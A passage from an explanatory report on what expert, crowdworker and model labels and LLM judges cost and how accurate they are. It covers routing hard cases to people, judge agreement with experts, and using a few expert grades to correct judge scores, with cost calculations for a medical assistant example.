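Li and colleagues then had the model check each final answer against an answer key before comparing anything else. Accuracy rose to about 80% on both maths and multiple choice, while the price rose only to 0.35 yuan. Satisfaction was five prompts higher than before training. GPT-3.5 is long out of date and 240 prompts is a small test, but the risk remains wherever a wrong answer can look good. The price excludes the answer keys, which in medicine might have to come from physicians.

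### Experts, crowdworkers and models on the same items

A comparison of human and model labels is easier to interpret when both cover the same texts. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, crowdworkers and GPT-5.2 labelled the same 3,800 TikTok comments as hostile to immigrants or not. The human labels cost $316, or 8.3 cents each, while GPT-5.2's cost $4.10, or about a tenth of a cent each. The researchers used the labels to train four small classifiers and scored the classifiers by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to hostile and other comments.

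With the same number of labels, three classifiers scored about the same whether they were trained on labels from GPT-5.2 or from crowdworkers, and a fourth scored higher with GPT-5.2's labels (0.760 against 0.726). Labelling 24,774 comments with GPT-5.2 cost $28. Three classifiers trained on this larger set scored 0.024 to 0.045 higher than they did with the human labels. The other classifier scored lower than it did with either the smaller GPT-5.2 set or the human labels.

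These results depended on how the researchers asked the questions. People and models answered two questions about each comment: whether it referred to immigrants or immigration, and whether it portrayed them negatively. When GPT-5.2 answered a single broad question instead, scores at 3,800 labels fell by 0.018 to 0.050. Even with the two better questions, GPT-5.2 flagged comments about border control as hostile 49 percentage points more often than people did. A second model, Qwen3.5, had the same fault, so buying more labels from either model would repeat the error.

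The price ratio here is about 77 to 1. The advantage isn't new, since the paper cites a 2023 study by Gilardi and colleagues in which ChatGPT was more accurate than crowdworkers at about a thirtieth of the cost. But both comparisons are with crowdworkers, not experts. One expert relabelled 120 of the test comments and agreed with the crowd's majority 88% of the time. This supports using the crowd's verdicts as the standard, but it doesn't show how well a model trained on expert labels would have performed.

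*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* compares an expert's labels with those of crowdworkers, computer science students and the open model Gemma-3 27B. The expert was a doctoral student with experience of the task, and all of them labelled the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. The easier task was to record which aspects a sentence mentioned, such as food or service, and whether the opinion was positive. The harder task also required the exact words that named the aspect. The table gives the scores, out of 100, of a Llama 3.1 8B model after training on each set of labels.

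| Source of training labels | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 85.6 | 65.5 |
| Students | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 84.9 | 66.2 |
| Expert | 86.4 | 71.5 |

On the easier task, it hardly mattered who made the labels. On the harder one, the expert's labels gave results 6 points higher than the crowdworkers' and 5 points higher than Gemma's. This is the best direct evidence that expertise helps more as the task gets harder.

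The evidence is thin, though. It comes from one expert, who revised existing labels instead of starting from scratch. Other specialists made the test's answer key using similar conventions, so some of the expert's advantage may come from following those conventions closely. The comparison also holds the number of labels constant, not the budget. Running a model like Gemma on the researchers' own hardware would cost at most a quarter of a cent per sentence, so for the price of 1,000 expert labels a developer could get hundreds of thousands from Gemma. GPT-5.2 Pro would cost about 36 cents per sentence, close to the price of three crowdworkers.

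Gemma's five attempts at the harder task agreed with one another 90% of the time, far more than the students did. But the model trained on Gemma's labels was worse than the one trained on the students' labels.

### Combining good and cheap labels

Mallen and Belrose found a range of budgets in which using both kinds of label together beat using either alone. The Georgia Tech team divided $13,000 between human and synthetic pairs, spending 95% to 99% of it on human pairs, but almost every mixture did worse than the better of the two sources. On summarization, Llama won 52% to 56% of comparisons when trained on the mixtures, 59% when trained on human data alone, and 72% when trained on synthetic data alone.

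Synthetic pairs are so cheap that a small share of the budget buys most of the data. If 95% of a $13,000 budget goes to human helpfulness pairs, that $12,350 buys 9,500 of them, and the remaining $650 buys about 64,000 synthetic pairs. The order of training may also matter. Mallen and Belrose trained on the good labels last, to correct what the model had learned from the cheap ones, while the Georgia Tech team combined both sources in a single dataset. Nobody has tested whether the order explains the different results.

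Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, trained reward models on 45,000 human preferences from Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and 110,000 labels from Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Pooling the two sets worked no better than using the human labels alone. When each example had its own weight, the mixture worked better than either source alone.

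To set the weights, a developer needs a small set of trusted labels, which Driss and colleagues call the target set. Their method trains a reward model and calculates how slightly increasing the weight of each training example would change the model's errors on the target set. It then raises the weights of examples that reduce those errors, lowers the others and trains again. This gives more weight to cheap labels that agree with the experts and can reduce the weight of misleading ones to zero.

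The method suggests holding some expert labels back from training and using them to set the weights. With a fixed number of trusted science, maths and coding pairs, Driss and colleagues got their best results by keeping 250 for this purpose and training on the rest. This worked better than training on all the pairs at every size they tried. At $25 a label, 250 pairs would cost $6,250.

Weighting also made ordinary preferences more useful for specialist questions. On the science, maths and coding test, a reward model trained on 155,000 unweighted Arena preferences typically gave the preferred answer a probability of 52%, hardly better than guessing. With weights, this rose to 57%, which is still low. Setting the weights took a target set of 6,796 pairs and several complete training runs, though the weights can carry over from a small model to a larger one. Driss and colleagues scored the reward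 models against held-out labels, not with a model judge, but they didn't use the reward models to train a chatbot.

### Sending only the hard cases to people

Instead of buying two separate sets of labels, a developer can have a model label everything and pay people to correct the labels that are most likely to be wrong. This is called routing. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested a version that works in rounds:

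1. GPT-4o chooses the better answer in every pair.
2. A reward model trains on those choices and scores all the answers.
3. The method ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's choice. Where they agree strongly, the label is probably right.
4. Where they disagree strongly, the method reverses the label without asking anyone. People label doubtful pairs near that point.
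5. A new reward model trains on the human labels and the safest of GPT-4o's, with each human label repeated, typically four times, so that the cheap ones don't drown it out.

On a dataset of chatbot conversations, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% after people had labelled 6% of the pairs. On summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after they had labelled 7%. Routing added 15.9 times as much accuracy per human label as random selection did on the conversations, and 5.3 times as much on the summaries.

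Having physicians label 10,000 pairs would cost $250,000. Using model labels at a cent each, with physicians labelling only 6% of the pairs, would cost $15,100.

However, Xu and colleagues' accuracy figures look too high for ordinary human labels. After the method relabelled the whole conversation dataset, the reward model matched 91.8% of the test labels. But annotators of that dataset's helpfulness conversations agreed with one another only about 63% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, even a perfect model would match only about three-quarters of their labels. The test labels were therefore probably much more predictable than real annotators' labels, and a project with real annotators would probably need more than 6%.

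Chatbots trained on the routed labels also did better than those trained entirely on human labels, winning 58.1% of comparisons against the starting model, versus 55.7%. A model judge decided those comparisons too. Xu and colleagues attribute the advantage to removing noisy human labels.

*The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system at the retailer Wayfair that decides whether a photo can be a product's main image. A cheap model was right 68.0% of the time, and letting it reason at length raised this only to 69.3%. Sending 21.7% of the images to people brought accuracy to 82.8%.

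That figure counts every human decision as correct. About 78% of the automatic labels, which nobody checked, were right. Sending the same number of images to people at random would have given about 75% overall, so choosing which images to send added roughly 8 points. A simpler rule based on the model's stated confidence did almost as well, at 82.0%. The router also learned from 6,550 labelled images that Wayfair already had from preparing the launch. Paying physicians to label a training set of that size would cost about $164,000, more than routing could save on many projects.

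How much routing saves depends on how many cases the model can take over and what it costs:

saving = share of cases the model takes over × (1 − model price / human price)

*Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) reports that models reduced human work by 27%, 52% and 85% on three kinds of problem video. Models run on the company's own computers cost 6.8% as much as a person, and at that price the formula gives savings of 25% to 79%, which matches the reported range. Commercial models cost 34% to 51% as much as a person, which would lower the savings to 13% to 56%. When the human labelers are physicians, the model's price hardly matters, so the saving depends almost entirely on how many cases the model can safely take.

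Other designs change what happens to the doubtful cases or how the developer chooses them:

- *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) gives each source of labels its own price and looks for the cheapest way to assign the work. An expert takes over when uncertainty passes a threshold.
- Hybrid preference routing, which Miranda and colleagues introduced in 2025, predicts how well a reward model would do with different divisions of the data between people and AI, then picks the best. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) notes that their experiments didn't extend to training a chatbot. Its own successor method chooses which comparisons people label according to how well the labels would represent different groups of users.
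- In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025), doubtful pairs go to a stronger model instead of a person.
- For *CropReward* (2026), which concerns the cropping of photographs, people labelled all 106,995 pairs. Five model judges only decided how many people each pair needed: two if the judges were unanimous, and four or six if they were split.

The *CropReward* design is the most cautious, because no model verdict becomes a training label, but it needs at least two human labels per pair. The other designs rely on the model being unsure when it is wrong. In the hate speech study, picking the comments that classifiers were least sure about was not reliably better than picking at random, possibly because the researchers had already filtered out irrelevant comments. A router would also miss errors that a model makes with high confidence. Errors made with more than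 90% confidence were 11% to 30% of all errors by classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels.

Routing also leaves experts with the most difficult work. If the 600 pairs in the medical example took twice as long as average, the physicians would cost $30,000 instead of $15,000, still far less than $250,000. They would probably disagree with each other more often too, since the HealthBench physicians disagreed most where the question was unclear. The developer would also need physicians to check some of the labels the model was sure about, to catch confident mistakes. If they checked 300 at random, for $7,500, and found no mistakes, the developer could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of those labels were wrong.

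## What model judges cost and how far they match experts

The cent per label in the routing example is realistic for a short answer and a mid-priced model. A verdict can cost anywhere from a tenth of a cent to nearly a dollar, depending on the model and how much text it reads and writes. Even the most expensive of these is far cheaper than a physician's verdict. How often a model judge agrees with experts is harder to establish than its price, and measuring this can cost more than the judging itself.

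### What sets the price of a verdict

AI companies charge by the token, at one price for text the model reads and a higher price for text it writes, including its reasoning. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on preference training, lists the terms that make up a judge's bill. They combine as follows:

cost = items × calls per item × retries × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

In the formula, "retries" means the average number of attempts per usable verdict. The table applies the formula to the 1,000 medical answers, assuming one attempt per verdict. The token counts are invented, but the prices are OpenAI's from spring 2026, as listed in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) and *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*.

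| Judge | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per answer | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, brief verdict | 2,000 | 500 | 0.1 cents | $1 |
| GPT-5.4, brief verdict | 2,000 | 500 | 1.25 cents | $12.50 |
| GPT-5.4, eight brief verdicts | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6.5 cents | $65 |
| GPT-5.4, long reasoning | 2,000 | 5,000 | 8 cents | $80 |
| GPT-5.4, brief verdict on a long patient record | 52,000 | 500 | 13.75 cents | $137.50 |
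| GPT-5.2 Pro, long reasoning | 2,000 | 5,000 | 88 cents | $882 |

The most expensive judge in the table costs over 800 times as much as the cheapest, but less than 4% of the physicians' $25,000.

Judging costs more when models use tools or discuss an answer with each other, because the judge has to reread everything that came before. If a GPT-5.4 judge took ten steps over one answer and wrote 500 tokens at each, the verdict would cost about 18 cents instead of 1.25, before any discount for repeated text. Search results or files would add more. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods in which several model judges work together for more than ten rounds per item. Running them in full on the strongest models was too expensive, so the team used GPT-5.4 mini.

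Published costs show a similar spread. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to check whether models' explanations of persuasive images were grounded in what the images showed. Each check cost about 1.7 cents and took two seconds. Paying three crowdworkers $12 an hour to spend a minute each on the same check would cost 60 cents, about 35 times as much, not counting recruitment and training.

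Long reports cost more to grade. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI research agents on 144 questions, with an average of 306 criteria per question. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro graded all 2,304 reports for $629, or 27 cents per report and less than a tenth of a cent per criterion. If a person needed 35 seconds per criterion, as in the Japanese medical project, grading one report would take three hours and cost about $300 at the running example's price.

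Grading can still cost more than producing the work. The cheapest agent in *DRBench Pro*, built on DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrote a report for 1.25 cents, and grading it cost 22 times as much. Reports from Claude Opus 5 cost $1.81 each, nearly seven times the cost of grading.

OpenAI's judge for replications of AI research was much more expensive. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) asked AI agents to reproduce the results of 20 research papers from scratch. The judge checked each submission against an average of 416 criteria, and for each one it read the paper, the full list of criteria and up to ten files of code. With o3-mini, this cost about $66 per submission. An expert needed tens of hours, and even 20 hours at $100 an hour would cost $2,000, about 30 times as much.

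Starace and colleagues also offer a version that grades only the code, without running it to see whether the results match. This cuts the cost of judging to about $10, but scores on the two versions were only weakly correlated, so the saving comes partly from measuring something different.

Judging cost about 16 cents per criterion in *PaperBench* and 0.09 cents in *DRBench Pro*. That 180-fold gap greatly overstates how far prices fell between 2025 and 2026, because checking whether a report mentions a fact takes far less reading than checking a codebase. Accuracy relative to price is a better measure of the trend. In *PaperBench*, GPT-4o cost $120 per submission and scored 0.73 on macro-F1, where random guessing scored 0.49. The newer o3-mini scored 0.83 for little more than half the price. But a developer that always buys the strongest model may not see its bill fall. GPT-5.2 Pro cost $168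 per million output tokens, more than 11 times as much as GPT-5.4.

### When repeated votes are worth buying

A model judge can give the same answer a 7 on one attempt and an 8 on the next. Averaging several scores reduces this randomness, and extra scores are relatively cheap when the provider charges for the input only once.

Lail and Markham, who work for the evaluation company Composo AI, measured the benefit of averaging several scores on 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2. In this public test, a judge scores four answers from 1 to 10 and must give the correct one the highest score. GPT-5.4 succeeded 71.7% of the time with one score per answer and 81.5% with the average of eight, at five times the cost. Most of the gain came from the first three scores. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, reached 81.5% with eight scores per answer and one extra sentence of instructions about what to look for,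 at roughly a quarter of the cost of GPT-5.4 with eight scores.

Much of that gain comes from breaking ties. Lail and Markham counted every tie for first place as a mistake, and eight votes cut ties from 20.4% of examples to 4.5%. If every tie had been between the correct answer and one other, choosing between them at random would have raised the single-vote score to about 82% and the eight-vote score to about 84%. The benefit of extra votes is therefore probably smaller for a developer that only needs a pass or fail.

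Some answers need more votes than others. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, worked out how to divide a fixed number of queries so that the largest error on any one answer is as small as possible. The best number of votes for an answer is proportional to the variance of its scores:

votes for an answer = total votes × its variance / sum of all variances

Suppose one answer's scores have a variance of 0.1, another's have a variance of 0.9, and the developer has ten votes to divide between them. If each answer gets five votes, the second answer's mean score has a standard error of 0.42. If the first gets one vote and the second gets nine, both means have a standard error of 0.32.

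Developers don't know the variances in advance, so the method first queries the judge equally often about every answer to estimate them. Each further query goes to the answer with the highest estimated variance relative to the number of queries it has already received. In simulations with 1,000 answers and GPT-4.1 nano as the judge of helpfulness, the largest error was 0.265 points after 50,000 queries. With equal allocation, it was 0.413 points after 50,000 queries and 0.291 after 100,000.

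Saha and colleagues conclude that their method roughly halves the queries needed. They tested two small judge models on four qualities, such as correctness and verbosity. In four of the eight combinations, the method matched or beat equal allocation even when equal allocation had twice as many queries. In the other four, the method's largest error was 6% to 22% higher than that of equal allocation with twice as many queries.

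The method also needs many more votes than most developers would buy. Estimating the variances took about 20 queries per answer, and a poor choice of settings eliminated the advantage. Avoiding 50,000 queries saves $625 at 1.25 cents a query, but only about $50 at GPT-5.4 nano's price. As with physicians, a developer that wants only an average score should usually judge more answers instead.

Lail and Markham tried scoring with a small model and calling a larger one when the small model's scores varied. Variation was only a weak sign of error, and the method did no better than taking eight votes with clearer instructions at a similar price.

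### How closely judges match experts

Model judges agree with people most closely when the criterion leaves little room for opinion. A typical criterion in *DRBench Pro* is that a report on a type of video game must state that the 1980 game *Rogue* gave the genre its name. Ten annotators with PhD-level training checked 3,695 such criteria across 12 reports. Two people labelled each one independently, and a third settled disagreements. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a macro-F1 of 0.893 against the final labels.

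When the judges had to distinguish criteria that a report partially met from those it missed, Gemini's score fell to 0.806 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 0.865 to 0.630. Asking only whether a criterion is fully met costs no more and gives more reliable verdicts, but a report then gets no credit for criteria it nearly meets.

Business advice is harder to judge. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 experts wrote 413 tasks from their own work in finance, marketing, product and general business. One task was a staffing decision in Germany that had to include the works council. Six models answered each task, and two experts graded every answer without knowing which model had written it. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, marked a checklist written for that task and ranked the six answers.

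Grading one task took each expert about five hours, or 50 minutes per answer. In total, the experts spent more than 4,000 hours, worth over $400,000 at the running example's price. They received stipends based on early-career salaries, so the actual cost was probably much lower.

DeepSeek V4 Pro then graded the same answers. Arnal and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The judge's ranking agreed with an individual expert's more closely, with an average tau of 0.47, than two experts' rankings agreed with each other, with an average of 0.34.

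Its scores were less accurate than that suggests, as the averages show:

| Model | Experts' score (1 to 5) | Judge's score (1 to 5) | Checklist met, experts | Checklist met, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
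| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

The judge ranked all six models in the same order as the experts but exaggerated the differences. The best and worst models were 1.10 points apart on the experts' scores and 1.82 apart on the judge's. A developer with a pass mark of 3 would accept Mistral Large on the experts' average but reject it on the judge's.

Arnal and colleagues attribute the judge's high correlation to these exaggerated scores. But stretching a scale doesn't change the order of the answers, so it can't raise Kendall's tau by itself. More likely, individual experts are inconsistent, so a steadier judge that follows the general trend agrees with each of them more often than they agree with one another. In that case, the judge could be good enough to rank these six models but not to decide whether any of them is ready for professional use. Arnal and colleagues tested only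 one judge.

### How combined labels make a judge look better

Some of the apparent agreement between model judges and people comes from how researchers measure it. They often combine several people's ratings into one label, such as the median, then compare how well the judge agrees with that label to how well the people agree with one another.

For example, suppose three physicians and a model judge are each right about 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. Any two physicians agree on 68% of pass-or-fail verdicts. The judge agrees with the majority of the three on 74%, because the majority is right about 90% of the time. The judge therefore looks better than a physician even though they are equally accurate.

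He and colleagues corrected for this in three sets of software engineering ratings by measuring how well each person agreed with the median of the others. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement.

| What people rated | Judge | Judge and median | People with each other | One person and median of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability of code | Mistral Large | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
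| How well a note explains why code changed | GPT-4 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| How well a note describes what changed | GPT-4 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Content of summaries, Java code | GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Content of summaries, Python code | GPT-4-turbo | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

The judges do better than people in the first two rows under the usual comparison, but in none under the fairer one. The readability gap in the fairer comparison is small enough to be due to chance.

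Selecting items because raters disagreed on them makes those raters look worse on those items, so a model judge can also seem to do especially well on the items that people dispute most. When all three raters gave a code summary's content different scores, GPT-4-turbo appeared to be far ahead of them. But when He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place and selected disputed items using the other raters, that person appeared to have a similar lead.

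Newer judges didn't consistently close the gap. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.60 and 0.64 on notes about why code changed, below the much older GPT-4. This test may underrate the newer models because He and colleagues reused prompts chosen for the older ones. The raters included students and volunteers, so the results show how well judges match ordinary raters of code rather than senior engineers.

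The problem with combined labels doesn't explain the result in *EuroExec*, because the judge also agreed better with individual experts. Patwardhan and colleagues also compared *GDPval*'s automatic grader with individual experts, and it fell five percentage points short of expert agreement. *DRBench Pro* combined its labels, so Gemini's 0.893 doesn't show that it is as reliable as one annotator.

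### Errors that extra judgments don't remove

As with cheap training labels, buying more verdicts doesn't remove mistakes that a judge repeats. Suppose a judge passes 5 percentage points too many medical answers because it favors a confident tone. Judging 1,000 answers gives a margin of error of about 2.6 points, and judging 100,000 reduces it to 0.3 points for $1,250. The result looks more precise, but the pass rate is still 5 points too high. Asking the same judge about each answer eight times doesn't correct this error either.

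Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, separate two causes of wrong verdicts. A judge is biased when something irrelevant changes its verdict, such as the answers' length, formatting or order. It makes an ordinary error when it lacks the knowledge or reasoning to identify the better answer. Biases and ordinary errors cost different amounts to fix. Showing each pair of answers in both orders balances out a preference for the first answer and only doubles the number of calls. A judge that lacks the current treatment guideline needs it added to the prompt, which increases input tokens, or must be replaced with a more capable and possibly more expensive model.

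When the GPT-6 Astra judge of image explanations disagreed with the human majority, it usually rejected an explanation that people accepted (33 of 42 disagreements). People accepted 96% of the explanations it approved. A developer that only needs a supply of good explanations can use this judge, since a wrongly rejected one costs little to replace. But using it to measure what share of explanations is good would give too low a figure, even with a larger sample.

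### What it costs to check a judge

The number of expert labels needed to check a judge depends on how precisely the developer wants to know its accuracy. If the true agreement rate is p, the 95% margin of error with n labels is about:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a judge that agrees with physicians 85% of the time, each at $25 per judgment:

| Answers checked | Margin of error | One physician each | Two physicians each |
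|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±9.9 points | $1,250 | $2,500 |
| 100 | ±7.0 points | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| 400 | ±3.5 points | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 points | $25,000 | $50,000 |

The last column matters because the developer can't interpret the 85% without knowing how often two physicians agree. GPT-5.4 could judge the same 400 answers for $5, so having physicians check its verdicts costs thousands of times as much as producing them.

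The same is true of published projects. Huang and colleagues' annotators made at least 7,390 judgments to test Gemini on 12 reports. At 35 seconds each, that is 72 hours, or about $7,200 at $100 an hour, more than ten times what Gemini cost for all 2,304 reports. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers made 3,069 judgments of AI-written legal work. *JudgmentBench* values their time at $48,500, or about $16 per judgment, using rates of $1,000 an hour for lawyers from its partner firms and $125 for the others. Even if all of them had cost $125 an hour, they would have spent less than eight minutes on each judgment on average, well below the suggested limit of 20.

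Choosing carefully which answers experts label can make it cheaper to check a model judge against them. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues derived a limit on how many labels are needed to estimate the intraclass correlation, a measure of how closely two sets of scores match. They also tested seven ways of choosing answers, and the best result was an estimate 41% more precise than the one from random selection.

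A later method from the same group uses other models to find a representative sample. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, proceed as follows:

1. The judge and several other models score every item.
2. The method calculates how well the judge agrees with the other models across all items.
3. It draws 20 random samples of the size the developer can afford.
4. It picks the sample in which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to the overall figure.
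5. Experts label only that sample.

This works if a sample that represents the judge's agreement with other models also represents its agreement with experts. Unell, Boneh and colleagues tested it with five judges and 15 sets of human ratings, using samples of 5 to 50 items out of 300. The average error was 18.7% lower than with random samples, and the method needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. In a medical example, 25 labels gave the same accuracy as 50 random ones, which saved $1,041.67 at $500 an hour and five minutes per label.

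But a developer picks a sample only once, and in a single attempt the method beat random selection just 54% of the time. At 50 labels, it beat random selection less than half the time on two of the four measures of agreement. It did worse than random selection on some datasets, probably because the models' agreement with each other was a poor guide there. A developer can't tell beforehand whether its own data will be like that. Using four extra models to score 300 answers would cost about $15 at GPT-5.4's price, while saving 25 labels is worth $625 at the running example's price.

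The saving is also small compared with the harm that being wrong could do. With 50 labels, a judge that agrees with physicians 85% of the time could easily appear to agree 75% or 95% of the time. An estimate that rough isn't precise enough for a decision about patients, even if it takes half as many labels to reach.

### Checking again when something changes

A check of a model judge applies only to the judge, prompt and kind of answer tested. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) propose that anyone using a model judge should record its version, the date of use, its cost and how it was tested. Users should also say how they will maintain or retire an evaluation that keeps changing. *LLJ Cards* doesn't estimate the cost of this maintenance, which depends heavily on what has changed.

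A developer that switches to a new judge can test it on answers that experts have already graded. With 400 labelled answers, that costs about $5. Starace and colleagues published their expert-graded submissions partly so that people could test future judges this way. But a developer that tries dozens of prompts on the same 400 answers will eventually find one that does well on them by luck. To avoid this, Lail and Markham fixed their extra instructions before collecting any data. A small set of labels that nobody uses for tuning gives a fairer final check.

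If the tested model changes, nobody has graded its new answers, and the old check of the judge may no longer hold. A better model can make subtler mistakes, and *GDPval*'s grader was least reliable on the strongest OpenAI models. A developer that releases four versions of its medical assistant a year and has physicians grade 400 answers from each would spend $40,000 a year on these checks. GPT-5.4's verdicts on 1,000 answers from every version would cost $50.

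A smaller recheck saves money but catches only large changes. If agreement was 85% on the original 400 answers, 100 new labels, costing $2,500 in total, would reliably reveal a fall of about 11 percentage points but would usually miss a fall of 5.

The experts may change too. Arnal and colleagues warn that adding new models to *EuroExec* will get harder as they lose access to the people who graded the first six models, and that new graders would give different scores. A developer whose graders change also has to pay the new ones to regrade some of the old answers. Otherwise it can't tell whether a lower score comes from a worse model or from stricter graders.

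## Splitting an evaluation budget between experts and model judges

A developer that pays physicians to check a model judge can use the same labels to correct the judge's scores. In the running example, this roughly halves the cost of measuring a pass rate precisely. The saving shrinks as the tested model improves, and for the strongest models it has a proven limit.

### Correcting many model verdicts with a few expert ones

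The standard method is prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and four co-authors introduced in the journal *Science* in 2023. It has four steps:

1. The judge grades every answer.
2. Experts grade a random sample of the same answers.
3. For each answer in the sample, the developer subtracts the judge's score from the expert's, then averages these gaps.
4. The developer adds the average gap to the judge's average over all the answers.

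corrected score = judge's average on all answers + average of (expert score − judge score) on answers both graded

Suppose the judge passes 75% of 10,000 answers. Physicians grade a random 500 of them and pass 350 (70%), while the judge passes 380 of the same 500 (76%). The judge's pass rate on the sample is 6 percentage points above the physicians', so subtracting 6 points from its overall 75% gives a corrected pass rate of 69%. This is lower than the physicians' 70% because the judge passed a larger share of the sample than of all the answers, which suggests that the sample was slightly easier than the rest.

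The correction works whatever the cause of the judge's bias. If the judge passes too many answers because it favours a confident tone, it does so in the random sample too, and the average gap cancels the excess. The remaining error is random:

variance = variance of judge's scores / answers judged + variance of the gap / answers graded by experts

Having the model judge more answers makes the first part tiny at little cost. The second part is small if the judge is usually right, because the gap between its score and the expert's is then zero on most answers. A poor judge can make the result less precise than the experts' labels alone, so a later version multiplies the judge's scores by a weight that depends on how useful they are. With the best weight, the corrected score is at least as precise as the experts' average.

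A developer can't skip the expert labels by modelling the judge's bias. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved this for judges that compare pairs of answers, in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* If longer answers keep winning, either the judge is biased towards length or the longer answers are better, and both explanations fit the verdicts equally well. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons didn't help show which was true. Telling them apart takes a few trusted labels, or a test in which the judge is given the same content at two lengths. Correcting for the bias helped only some of the 15 judges tested. With five cheap, biased models, it found 1 to 1.6 more of the five best answers in a set of 30, but it made no difference with frontier models.

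"Unbiased" here means only that the result matches what the physicians would have said on average. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, object that prediction-powered inference treats a single human rating of each item as correct. A physician who finds both verdicts reasonable still has to pick one, and the correction reproduces that arbitrary choice. Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters mark every verdict they consider reasonable. When the researchers compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the judge chosen using the usual agreement measures performed 34% worse than the one chosen using their method.

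The corrected score also depends on how lenient the physicians are. If 20 physicians share the work, differences in their leniency add about as much variance as the sampling of 1,000 answers does, based on the HealthBench estimate of those differences. No model judge can reduce the variance that comes from leniency.

### The best share of answers to send to experts

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out how to divide a budget between a weak rater, which grades everything, and a strong rater, which grades a random share. The strong rater can be a physician or just a larger model. The best share is:

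best share = √((judge cost / expert cost) × judge error / (expert variance − judge error))

Judge error is the average squared difference between the judge's score and the expert's. For pass-or-fail verdicts, judge error is how often the two disagree, and expert variance is the pass rate multiplied by the fail rate. Under the formula, the share of answers sent to experts rises when the judge is less accurate. It also rises when judging costs more, because making up for a small expert share by judging extra answers is then expensive.

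Suppose physicians pass 70% of the medical assistant's answers, and a judge that costs $0.05 per answer disagrees with them on 10%. The expert variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so:

best share = √((0.05 / 25) × 0.10 / (0.21 − 0.10)) = 0.043

About 4.3% of answers should go to physicians. The number of answers the developer needs comes from the variance of the corrected score:

variance = (expert variance − judge error + judge error / share) / number of answers

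In the original $25,000 study, physicians graded all 1,000 answers, which gives a variance of 0.21 / 1,000 = 0.00021 and a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points at 95% confidence. When the judge grades every answer and physicians grade 4.3% of them, the numerator is 2.46, so matching that precision takes 2.46 / 0.00021, or about 11,700 answers. Physicians grade about 500 of them for $12,500 and the judge grades them all for about $600, for a total of roughly $13,000.

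The table compares other ways of reaching the same margin of 2.8 points.

| Share sent to physicians | Answers needed | Physician judgments | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 11,700 | 500 | $13,000 |
| 10% | 5,300 | 530 | $13,500 |
| 20% | 2,900 | 580 | $14,700 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 740 | $18,500 |
| 100%, no judge | 1,000 | 1,000 | $25,000 |

The exact share of answers sent to physicians matters little. Sending 10% costs about $400 more than the optimum but needs fewer than half as many answers, so it is more practical for most developers.

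All of these plans need more than 1,000 answers. A developer with only 1,000 can match the original margin of 2.8 points (a variance of 0.00021) only if physicians grade all of them. If physicians grade 500, the margin is 3.5 points with the judge and 4.0 without it. Using the judge provides more information about the answers the developer has, but doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having a limited sample of patients' questions.

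New answers are nearly free if the developer has a large supply of real questions. If each question costs money to collect or write, the developer pays that cost for every answer, so it belongs with the judge's price in the formula. At $5 per question, the best share rises to 43% and the saving on the whole study drops to 14%. At $50, the price of half an hour of a physician's time, the judge isn't worth using.

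### When the judge isn't worth using

Angelopoulos and colleagues' rule is that experts should grade everything if:

judge error ≥ expert variance × expert cost / (expert cost + judge cost)

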